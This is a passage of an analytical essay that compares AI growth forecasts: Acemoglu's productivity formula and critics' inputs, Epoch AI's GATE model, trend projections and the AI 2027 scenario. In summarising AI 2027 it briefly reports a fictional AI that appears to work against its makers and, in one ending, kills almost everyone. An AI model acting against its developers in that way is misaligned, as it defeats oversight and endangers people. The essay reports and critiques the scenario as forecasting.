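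Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks matters less in his calculation than commentators suggest. He applies it only to tasks exposed to AI, and most of what nurses do is left out because GPT-4 didn't rate it as exposed. AI Frontiers nonetheless describes nurses, teachers and skilled tradespeople as his "hard task" workers and presents hard tasks as what keeps his forecast low.

The distinction between easy and hard tasks matters more for later years. According to AI Frontiers, Korinek thinks difficulty is a continuum. An audio transcript, for example, is harder to check than a column of figures but easier than a medical diagnosis, and he expects AI to gradually become able to do harder tasks. If he is right, both the share of tasks exposed to AI and the savings on hard tasks will grow, and a ten-year forecast should allow for that.

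### Larger figures from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel use different values for the same four inputs and get a result ten times as large. The table replaces Acemoglu's values with theirs one at a time, and each row keeps the changes above it.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Share of economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
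| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 percentage points a year is 6.8% spread over ten years. Their change to the exposure figure affects the estimate most and is the least convincing. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks people do in them. Aghion and Bunel cite two studies that rated tasks, and both put exposure just under 20%. With 20% in place of 60%, Aghion and Bunel's formula gives 0.23 points a year.

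Their case for raising the 23% is better. They point out that Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper to deploy. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate it would be cost-effective to automate about half of exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost, since firms also need programmers and data. Those other costs are a good reason to choose a number below 50%, but not to keep it at 23%.

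The higher labour saving comes from including the programming trial and using the call centre's results after three months, when agents had learned to use the tool. Aghion and Bunel get 1.24 points a year at the top of every range they consider.

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), OECD economists use a slightly different version of the formula. They multiply the gain per task by exposure and by adoption, the share of firms that use AI in their core business. They take a gain of 30% from three trials. Unlike Acemoglu, they don't scale it down by labour's share of costs, because an employee who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Removing that scaling alone raises his estimate from 0.66% to 1.2%, and using 30% instead of his 27% brings it to 1.4%.

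*Miracle or Myth?* also replaces the 23% with adoption rates. It projects that 30% to about 60% of American firms will use AI this intensively by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads like electricity or like mobile phones. With Acemoglu's 20% exposure, the total is 1.8% to 3.6% over ten years. Reaching the paper's estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year requires an exposed share of roughly 30%. That share is plausible given the OECD's estimates for individual industries, which range from 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction and from 50% to 80% in finance, software and professional services.

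This is only a rough reconstruction. The adoption rates come from the OECD team's 2025 update, and their model also includes links between industries. Cheaper software lowers costs for the firms that buy it, which adds to the total gain. But if legal advice becomes cheap and nursing doesn't, people may spend a larger share of their income on nursing, where productivity grows slowly. This Baumol effect could reduce the gain considerably if AI helps only a few industries.

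According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same framework to data on how people use its model Claude and estimated a still larger gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, at least eleven times Acemoglu's figure. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but the gap also shows that the formula's result depends heavily on its inputs.

### Forecasting from what AI can do now

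Cunningham's criticism that Acemoglu assumes AI won't improve applies more to some inputs than others. The exposed share allows for new software built on 2023 models. The 23% figure is based on fixed costs, as Aghion and Bunel noted, and the 27% figure comes from tools that were already dated when the paper appeared. Participants in Noy and Zhang's trial, for example, used GPT-3.5, which is older than the model used to rate the tasks.

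Even if AI improved at these tasks, the forecast wouldn't rise much. The 81% productivity gain in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* equals a labour saving of about 45%. (The paper's projected gain of 175% can't be read as a cost saving either, because a saving can't exceed 100%.) Putting 45% into Acemoglu's formula gives a total gain of 1.1%. If task times then fell by another 8% a year for ten years, as the paper's trend suggests, the saving would reach 76% and the total gain 1.9%, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year.

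New tasks would make a much larger difference. If AI could profitably do another 10% of the economy's work, at Acemoglu's original saving of 14.4%, that would add 1.4%, twice his whole forecast. Erdil (2025) bases his objection on this point in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He redoes Acemoglu's calculation, gets about 0.8%, and calls it a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better". But he expects most of AI's future value to come from tasks it can't yet do, which add nothing in Acemoglu's formula.

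Erdil's best evidence is the record of earlier forecasts. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody could write such rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and answering questions. An economist using that table to estimate exposure would have missed much of the work in the trials Acemoglu cites.

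Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For other tasks, he reasons from the human brain, which he estimates performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI companies already train models with that much computing power, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI researchers have so far used perhaps 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between those two figures. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, because developers can use extra computing power to make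 up for a worse algorithm.

This calculation is much less reliable than Acemoglu's. Spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten expresses ignorance, and a different assumption would give a very different answer. But even a small chance of a large effect can add more to the average outcome than the rest of the forecast. For illustration, a 10% chance that AI would raise TFP by 20% over the decade would alone add 2 percentage points, three times Acemoglu's total. So 0.66% might be close to the most likely result and still be far too low as an average over all possible outcomes.

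### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's estimates have barely changed after two years of AI progress. In June 2026, he estimated that AI would raise TFP by about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He still thinks research on AI and productivity concentrates on easy, well-defined tasks that don't represent the wider economy.

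Acemoglu answers people like Erdil by saying that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". Both men think that today's kind of AI would have a modest effect and that AI able to do most human work would have an enormous one, but they disagree about how soon such capable AI will arrive. In April 2026 Acemoglu said that widespread automation wouldn't happen in the next few years, as Hemmadi reported in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (2026). He told Lichtenberg that current models can't sense the mood of a group or make unexpected connections between fields, and that they often fail where human judgement matters most.

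Todd's review of capability forecasts counts against this confidence, since it found that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. But tests usually have clear right answers, which makes them easy tasks in Acemoglu's sense, so rapid progress on them is weaker evidence about work such as managing a team or calming an angry customer.

Newer evidence suggests larger changes to some of Acemoglu's inputs than he has made. His estimate of the saving per task looks too low for professional work, though how well the trials represent ordinary jobs is still disputed. His remark about low investment in 2019 is out of date, now that 69% of firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI, even if most use it lightly. The 23% figure most needs replacing, because it describes the economics of computer vision at past prices and doubling it would double the forecast. A good estimate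 of which tasks are worth giving to today's language models would therefore be more useful for checking Acemoglu's forecast than another trial of how fast people write with them.

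## Epoch AI's growth model and its projections

Much of the dispute about Acemoglu's forecast is over how much of the economy's work AI can do. His formula takes an estimate of that share as an input, while Epoch AI's model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), calculates it. GATE starts with the world economy in 2025 and models a loop in which investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

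An imaginary "social planner" makes every decision in the model. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner aims to make the average household as well off as possible over its lifetime, discounting future consumption by 5% a year.

### From investment to computing power

GATE measures AI resources in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

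C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year. S is software efficiency, or how much each operation achieves compared with the start of 2025. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips.

Research raises both kinds of efficiency. Software efficiency grows each year at the rate

g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

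I is spending on software research, and θ is a constant that makes the formula match current progress. The exponent φ captures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ captures how much extra spending helps. The default λ is 0.14, so spending ten times as much on research makes efficiency grow only 38% faster. The separate term Λ falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches its maximum efficiency, which in GATE is 10,000 times the 2025 level. Hardware follows the same formula with different constants.

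Chip factories take about two years to build, so GATE adds a cost for buying chips quickly, which rises steeply with the speed of expansion. In the model, 30% of the chips also wear out each year.

### From computing power to automated tasks

The next equation gives f, the share of all economically useful tasks that AI can do:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log E − log E₀) / (log E₁ − log E₀)

E is the effective compute behind the most capable AI system, E₀ is the level at which automation starts to spread, and E₁ is the level at which AI can do everything. The share of tasks automated stays at 10% below E₀ and at 100% above E₁. By default, E₁ is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations and E₀ works out at about 4 × 10³⁰. Between the two, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks.

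Developers can raise E by training a larger model or by letting a model run for longer on each problem. With the default settings, running a model for longer can make up for using about 300 times less computation in training. A training run of about 10²⁸ operations is therefore enough for automation to start spreading, and one of 10³⁴ is enough to complete it. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

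The planner can cover the first part of that distance almost at once. By GATE's estimate, the world's available AI chips could perform about 10²⁸ operations a year in early 2025. If the planner used all of them for one training run, automation would start spreading after about a year. Real companies, however, compete for chips and train separate models. According to Epoch AI's research collection *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

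AI also needs computing power to do the work once it has learned how. GATE counts this in "digital workers":

N = (compute assigned to a task) / (compute needed to match one human worker)

The compute needed ranges from 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. If a model capable of the hardest task had existed in early 2025, the available chips could have run about 10,000 copies of it.

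### From automated tasks to output

GATE then combines human and digital workers into a single quantity, effective labour, and combines that with capital to get output:

W = (∫ (Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W is effective labour, and Lᵢ and Nᵢ are the human and digital workers doing task i. Y is world output and K is ordinary capital. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. It is always negative, so scarce tasks limit how much the others can contribute, and a more negative ρ tightens that limit. The default is −0.65.

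A is total factor productivity, which GATE holds constant. The model therefore leaves out technical progress except in computing, and growth comes from adding workers and machines. This fits Epoch's view that broad automation matters more than automated research. Users can add a fixed supply of land or natural resources, but by default it has no effect on output.

### The default run

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The announcement of *GATE* three months earlier had put the share at 20%. By 2027 the world economy is growing by 23% a year. Growth in the model passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, so in this run AI can do nearly a third of the world's work by 2027, including physical work. Growth passes 30% when the share of tasks reaches 50% to 70%. In *Techno-prophets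 try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode in which two economists discuss the model and try out its settings, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put full automation at 2035 or 2040.

The planner invests so much because it knows from the start that AI will eventually do all work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth an enormous sum.

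Actual investment has been far lower. *GATE* puts AI investment in 2024 at around $200 billion, less than a hundredth of the planner's figure for 2025. Spending has since grown quickly, and Epoch AI reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. But that is still far below 24%, so the 23% growth in 2027 depends on a surge of spending that didn't happen. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand.

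GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates, because the planner assigns everything directly, but its equations suggest that wages in a competitive economy could rise for years and then collapse. While some tasks still need people, plentiful machine labour makes those tasks more valuable, so wages rise. Once machines can do every task, no employer would pay a person more than a digital worker costs. At early 2025 prices, a digital worker for the hardest task would need about $1 million of chips, but this would fall to about $100 if software reached the model's maximum efficiency.

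Epoch also offers three optional settings that slow economic growth in the model. In one, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. In another, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. In the third, workers whose tasks have been automated never move to other tasks. With all three switched on, Potlogea and Ho found that growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still passed 30% around full automation.

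### What moves when an input changes

Benzell raised the compute needed for full automation to the highest value the website allows, 10⁴¹ operations, about 30,000 times the default. Projected world growth still reached 10% in 2030. He and Fradkin object that a model of AI's effects should allow for a future without a takeoff.

This result follows from how GATE sets E₀, the compute at which automation starts to spread. On a logarithmic scale, E₀ sits a fixed fraction of the way from the largest training run of early 2025 to E₁, the compute needed for full automation. When a user multiplies E₁ by 30,000, E₀ rises only about a hundredfold.

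Another input, the "FLOP gap", controls that fraction directly. By default, automation spreads over the last 55% of the distance. Fradkin changed this to 40%, which under the model's equations means that automation needs about 40 times more compute to start spreading. This change moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. The delay is short because the planner adds computing power extremely fast. If investment were closer to what companies actually spend, the same change would presumably delay the surge much longer.

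### What is measured and what is assumed

Epoch AI's documentation gives the reasoning behind each default. The table sorts the main ones from the best supported to the most speculative.

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 10¹⁸ operations a year | price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Growth in hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year | measured trend in chip price-performance |
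| Growth in software efficiency | 70% a year | measured on benchmarks, then lowered by judgement |
| Chips lost each year | 30% | failures in one supercomputer, 2012–19 |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | a review of research on capital and labour |
| Share of tasks already automated | 10% | mainly chosen to match spending on computing |
| FLOP gap | 55% | judgement from what Epoch calls weak evidence |
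| Compute for full automation | about 3 × 10³⁶ | comparisons with the human brain and evolution |

In Epoch's experience, the model's results depend mainly on the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap and the returns to research, all of which are speculative. Epoch considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations plausible for full automation, a hundred-millionfold range. Its estimate of how far extra research spending speeds up progress relies on data from Stockfish, a chess program, because better data wasn't available for other software.

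Epoch's outside reviewers were similarly divided. The economist Ben Golub praised GATE as a rich framework for linking AI to investment. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the website's results confusing, perhaps mostly because its parameters were so different from those he thinks likely.

GATE's account of how chips and algorithms improve is based on real data, but its link from computing power to automated work is close to a guess. Fradkin would have preferred less detail about computing and more thought about which jobs AI can do.

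### The bottleneck objection

The usual argument against explosive growth is that slow tasks hold back fast ones, as in Coey's example of the building inspector. GATE includes this effect through ρ, so the strength of the effect can be calculated.

Suppose digital workers are unlimited on every automated task, and people move to the tasks that remain. The production function then gives

W = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

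where L is the number of human workers and f is the automated share. If people can't move, the exponent is 1/ρ. The table shows how far automation could raise effective labour at most, compared with a world with no automation. The −5 columns use the strongest bottlenecks GATE allows.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stay |
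|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.5x | 1.07x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 2.9x | 2.3x | 1.15x |
| 90% | 345x | 35x | 16x | 1.6x |

Automating half of all tasks could multiply effective labour almost sixfold if bottlenecks are weak and workers are mobile, but it would add only 15% if bottlenecks are strong and workers are immobile.

The speed of automation matters just as much. With GATE's default settings, going from 10% to 30% of tasks automated raises the limit on effective labour by 89%. This allows effective labour to grow by about 24% a year if the change takes three years, but only about 3% a year if it takes twenty. Someone could therefore accept all of GATE's assumptions about bottlenecks and still expect fairly ordinary growth for decades if they think automation will spread slowly.

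Potlogea and Ho reply that bottlenecks were weaker in their simulations than they had expected. They report that even much stronger bottlenecks typically don't prevent a large acceleration in the first five years, though they give no growth rates for those runs. The arithmetic makes this plausible as long as people can move between tasks. Even at ρ = −5, the same three-year rise in automation would raise effective labour by 11% a year if they can move, compared with under 2% if they can't.

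The default ρ rests on indirect evidence. It comes from a review by Knoblach and colleagues of how easily the American economy substitutes capital for labour, whereas GATE uses it for how easily one task substitutes for another. GATE also uses a single ρ for every pair of tasks. Benzell points out that this treats trimming a hedge as being as good a replacement for driving a bus as any task is for any other. He and Fradkin give their own podcast as an example of automation that achieves little. Software now writes their transcripts, but without it they would probably publish none, so automating the task has hardly changed what they produce. Fradkin does expect large gains wherever AI takes over a whole production process, which could happen in some industries long before AI can do every task in the economy.

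GATE can't account for some delays. In the model, adding workers always gets more of a task done, but a trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years however many researchers work on it. GATE also doesn't require robots for physical work, since it treats a digital worker as a perfect substitute for a human in any task that AI has learned. In a July 2026 Epoch report on a related limit in AI research, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress, because someone or something has to divide up their work and recombine the results.

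Potlogea and Ho accept that no model can include every bottleneck, but they worry that adding more until growth looks normal would mean choosing the answer in advance. The concern is fair, but the default settings have the same problem. Under those settings, AI eventually does every task, so every bottleneck in the model is temporary. If 20% of tasks always needed people, with the other defaults unchanged, effective labour could grow about sixtyfold and then stall, ending the boom.

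### How much confidence Epoch places in the model

GATE's documentation describes the model's results as conditional forecasts, not as Epoch's own forecasts. It recommends using the model to understand general patterns, since the exact numbers are much less reliable.

Epoch AI warns more strongly about the end of the simulation, expecting GATE to predict badly once AI can do almost every task. In GATE, the main benefit of training a larger model is that it can do more human tasks, so the planner stops training new models once AI can do all of them. In reality, companies might keep training AI to do valuable things that no human can do. The warning covers the stage when growth is fastest, so GATE's growth figures above 30% are among its least reliable.

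Potlogea and Ho nevertheless think the simulations should change people's minds somewhat. They argue for optimism about AI's effect on growth, but with only moderate confidence. They disagree with people who put the probability that growth above 30% will be possible this century below 1% or above 99%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament might fall into the first group, since their median probability for a year of growth above 15% was only 2.5%.

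They also point out that GATE has critics on both sides. Sceptics say it leaves out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology. Some AI researchers say it is far too cautious, because it leaves out AI's contribution to science in general. It also can't represent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without much change in the rest of the economy. In GATE, software progress that fast would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year.

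Epoch's simulations are good evidence that AI able to do most human work could produce very fast growth even with substantial bottlenecks. They provide almost no evidence about when such AI will arrive, because the model's timing comes from its weakest assumptions. Acemoglu could accept the claim about growth without changing his forecast, since he already says that huge gains would require something close to AGI.

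I'd also question how Potlogea and Ho treat investment.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the planner's $25 trillion and real spending as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. It could equally be evidence that the model is wrong. Weakening the incentive to do research barely changed the 2025 figure, and adding uncertainty for investors only reduced it to about 15% of world output. They suggest other explanations for the gap, such as fear of regulation or the unknown cost of robots, but admit they can't identify the main one.

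### Projections from trends

Epoch also publishes forecasts that extend measured trends without assuming a planner or a theory of the whole economy. They are narrower than GATE's results and much easier to check.

Epoch AI projects how many AI models will exceed a given threshold of training compute. On current trends, it expects around 30 by the start of 2027, which is only weeks away, and over 200 by the start of 2030. It also gives a conservative and an aggressive scenario. The count includes only publicly announced models whose training compute Epoch can estimate, so it could be too low if companies disclose less.

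In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. It based the estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and on tests of how many users a chip can serve. GATE starts with 3.6 billion human workers, so the 33 to 171 million agents would equal 1% to 5% of the world's workforce. If they ran nonstop, they would work 4% to 20% as many hours as that workforce would on a 40-hour week.

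This estimate measures capacity and doesn't address how much of a person's job each agent could do. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The capacity estimate can be tested once the 2027 chips have shipped, and Epoch keeps a public database of chip sales, last updated on 24 November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

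Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that quickly.

This is a much faster fall than GATE's default rates of hardware and software progress imply, which together make effective compute two to three times cheaper each year. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that GATE is too cautious, because the two figures measure different things. *GATE* notes that developers may find it easier to make an existing ability cheaper than to create a new one, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. Falling costs let firms afford to use AI for more of the tasks it can already do, which bears directly on Acemoglu's 23%, but they are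 weaker evidence about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

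## AI 2027: how the scenario was made and what it says about the economy

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its central event is a software intelligence explosion, which GATE can't represent. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming in March 2027 and its research a few months later. By December 2027, AI is much better than the best human at every mental task.

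The story splits in October 2027, when a committee decides whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company builds a safer system and people stay in control.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more readable.

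### How the authors worked

The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then discarded the whole draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and collected comments from over 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI in the scenario speeds up its own development, and the team considers its dates much less reliable from then on.

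They say they aimed to be accurate but hope none of the scenario happens. They think writing out a whole course of events forces people to notice questions that a general argument would skip. Specific predictions also let others judge years later who was right. They offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read AI 2027, including Vice President Vance. The team has since published a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describing what it thinks should happen instead.

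The title caused some confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to Kokotajlo and Lifland.

A made-up forecast shows how both can be true. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the other 49% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 23%, and the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because the technology can be delayed indefinitely but can't arrive earlier than today. The most likely year is a reasonable choice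 for a story that needs a date, but it means AI 2027 depicts events moving faster than most of its authors expected.

### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research above all, because better models then help it build the next ones. The authors measure this effect with a research progress multiplier:

multiplier = weeks of research progress without AI ÷ weeks needed with AI

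If the company does in one week what would have taken a week and a half without AI, the multiplier is 1.5. It includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish running on the chips, so it can be far lower than the speedup on any one task, such as a tenfold speedup in writing code.

The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the authors think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, which grows at its usual speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore raises the overall pace to

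½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

times normal, which the authors round to five.

| Date in the scenario | AI system | Multiplier | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | codes well when given clear instructions, but is bad at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | nearly as good as top experts at building and running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | does all coding better, faster and more cheaply than people |
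| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10x | leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | better at AI research than any human |

In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the world's best programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because the company is short of computing power for experiments and its AI isn't yet good at deciding which experiments are worth running. AI 2027 calls this skill "research taste", and most of the later acceleration depends on AI acquiring it. The scenario therefore includes a bottleneck, though its size is a guess.

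The authors dated the later steps by estimating how long each would take if only humans worked on the software, then adjusting for AI's help. A step needing eight years of human work would take about four months if AI made the work 25 times faster on average. The authors think the progress they depict during 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so what takes a year in the story might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

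A high multiplier can't last, because research eventually runs into diminishing returns and physical limits. In the authors' example, human researchers would reach those limits after five to ten years, so AI working 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

### What happens to the economy

Most of AI 2027's economic predictions are asides in a story about AI companies and governments, and several appear only in footnotes. The table lists them in order.

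| Date in the scenario | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI companies' revenue triples; annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion |
| 2026 | OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing; the stock market rises 30% |
| Late 2026 | the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
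| July 2027 | hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped |
| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment is up 1% in a year |
| February 2028 | OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion (slowdown ending) |
| End of 2028 | new factories make a million robots a month (race ending) |
| Late 2029 | the Dow Jones index passes one million (race ending) |

The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's revenue and costs will both grow about threefold a year. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped write parts of AI 2027, worked out how OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027, in line with the scenario. It forecast only $32 billion from consumer and enterprise subscriptions. About two-thirds of the total would have to come from agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own. The revenue prediction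 therefore depends mainly on customers paying for AI to do whole pieces of work.

AI 2027 makes surprisingly mild predictions about jobs. In late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, and people who can manage teams of AIs are doing very well. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and economists still disagree about its effects. If a fifth of all jobs in 2024 were remote (an illustrative figure), that would be 5% of all jobs. Unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point, so most of the people displaced must have found other work or stopped looking.

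Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects more disruption than that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and places him among "the alarmed" in the debate over AI and jobs.

OpenBrain's secrecy partly explains the calm. The company keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research and releases only a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public, in July 2027. If real companies did the same, it would be hard to tell from employment figures what their best systems could do.

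Growth takes off only after that. GDP is "ballooning" by the end of 2027 in the race ending, and growth is "stratospheric" in 2028 in both. The nearest the authors come to a number is in a box on robots, where the AI Futures Project puts the acceleration at about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. They start from an economy that doubles every twenty years, which means growth of 3.5% a year. Speeding that up by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times, gives a doubling time of seven and a half months:

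20 years ÷ 10^1.5 ≈ 0.63 years

An economy growing that fast would triple every year. Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, a rate that would take more than two and a half years to double an economy.

In AI 2027, the growth comes from robots building factories that build more robots. For the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, this conversion goes about five times faster than the switch to war production in the 1940s. AI directs the work in special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules.

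AI 2027 estimates how quickly a robot economy could reproduce itself by comparing a car factory with its output. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces more than its own weight each year. But the plant assembles parts that other factories make from steel, glass and chips. A self-reproducing economy would also have to copy the mines, smelters and chip plants, and the comparison leaves out how long those take to build. Part of AI 2027's answer is that the robot economy could at first buy what it needs from the human one. It also notes that insects can double their numbers in weeks, which is only weak evidence about factories.

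AI 2027 gives no GDP growth rate for any particular year, and no figures for productivity, prices or the labour share. Its only statement about wages is that workers in the special zones earn "eye-popping salaries". Nothing in the scenario would look very strange in national statistics until late 2027, so before then those statistics are of little use for distinguishing it from far more cautious forecasts. Company revenue and AI's effect on research are better early tests.

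### The forecast behind the date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind AI 2027's forecast that AI might automate coding in 2027. Its simpler model extends the trend in METR's time horizon. METR measures this by recording how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then testing AI on the same tasks. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the AI itself may need only a few minutes.

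In March 2025 the best 80% time horizon was 15 minutes. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then had to guess how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Jurkovic guessed six weeks of work, while Lifland guessed ten years of work, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones.

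They also considered that progress might be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may take more. Lifland gave this case a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. The table shows the dates these assumptions produce, before adjusting for AI speeding up research or the time needed to make the system fast and cheap.

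| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

Although Lifland's requirement is 80 times longer than the other forecaster's, their forecasts are only eight months apart if each doubling takes less time than the last, compared with more than two years if every doubling takes the same time.

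AI 2027 favors a second, more complicated model. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed, then adds the time needed to go from those tasks to real work. Lifland's central estimates for the remaining steps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and FutureSearch's add up to about 75. They differ most on how long AI will take to learn to work without being given tests that show whether its code is right. Lifland allowed six months for this and FutureSearch eighteen. Acemoglu would class such work as hard, largely because there is no clear way to check the result.

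After also considering factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median forecast of 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, Jurkovic gave 2028 and FutureSearch gave 2033.

### The dispute over the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique after going through the model's code. Much of it concerned the faster-than-exponential curve. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and however many there are, they never add up to more than

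4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

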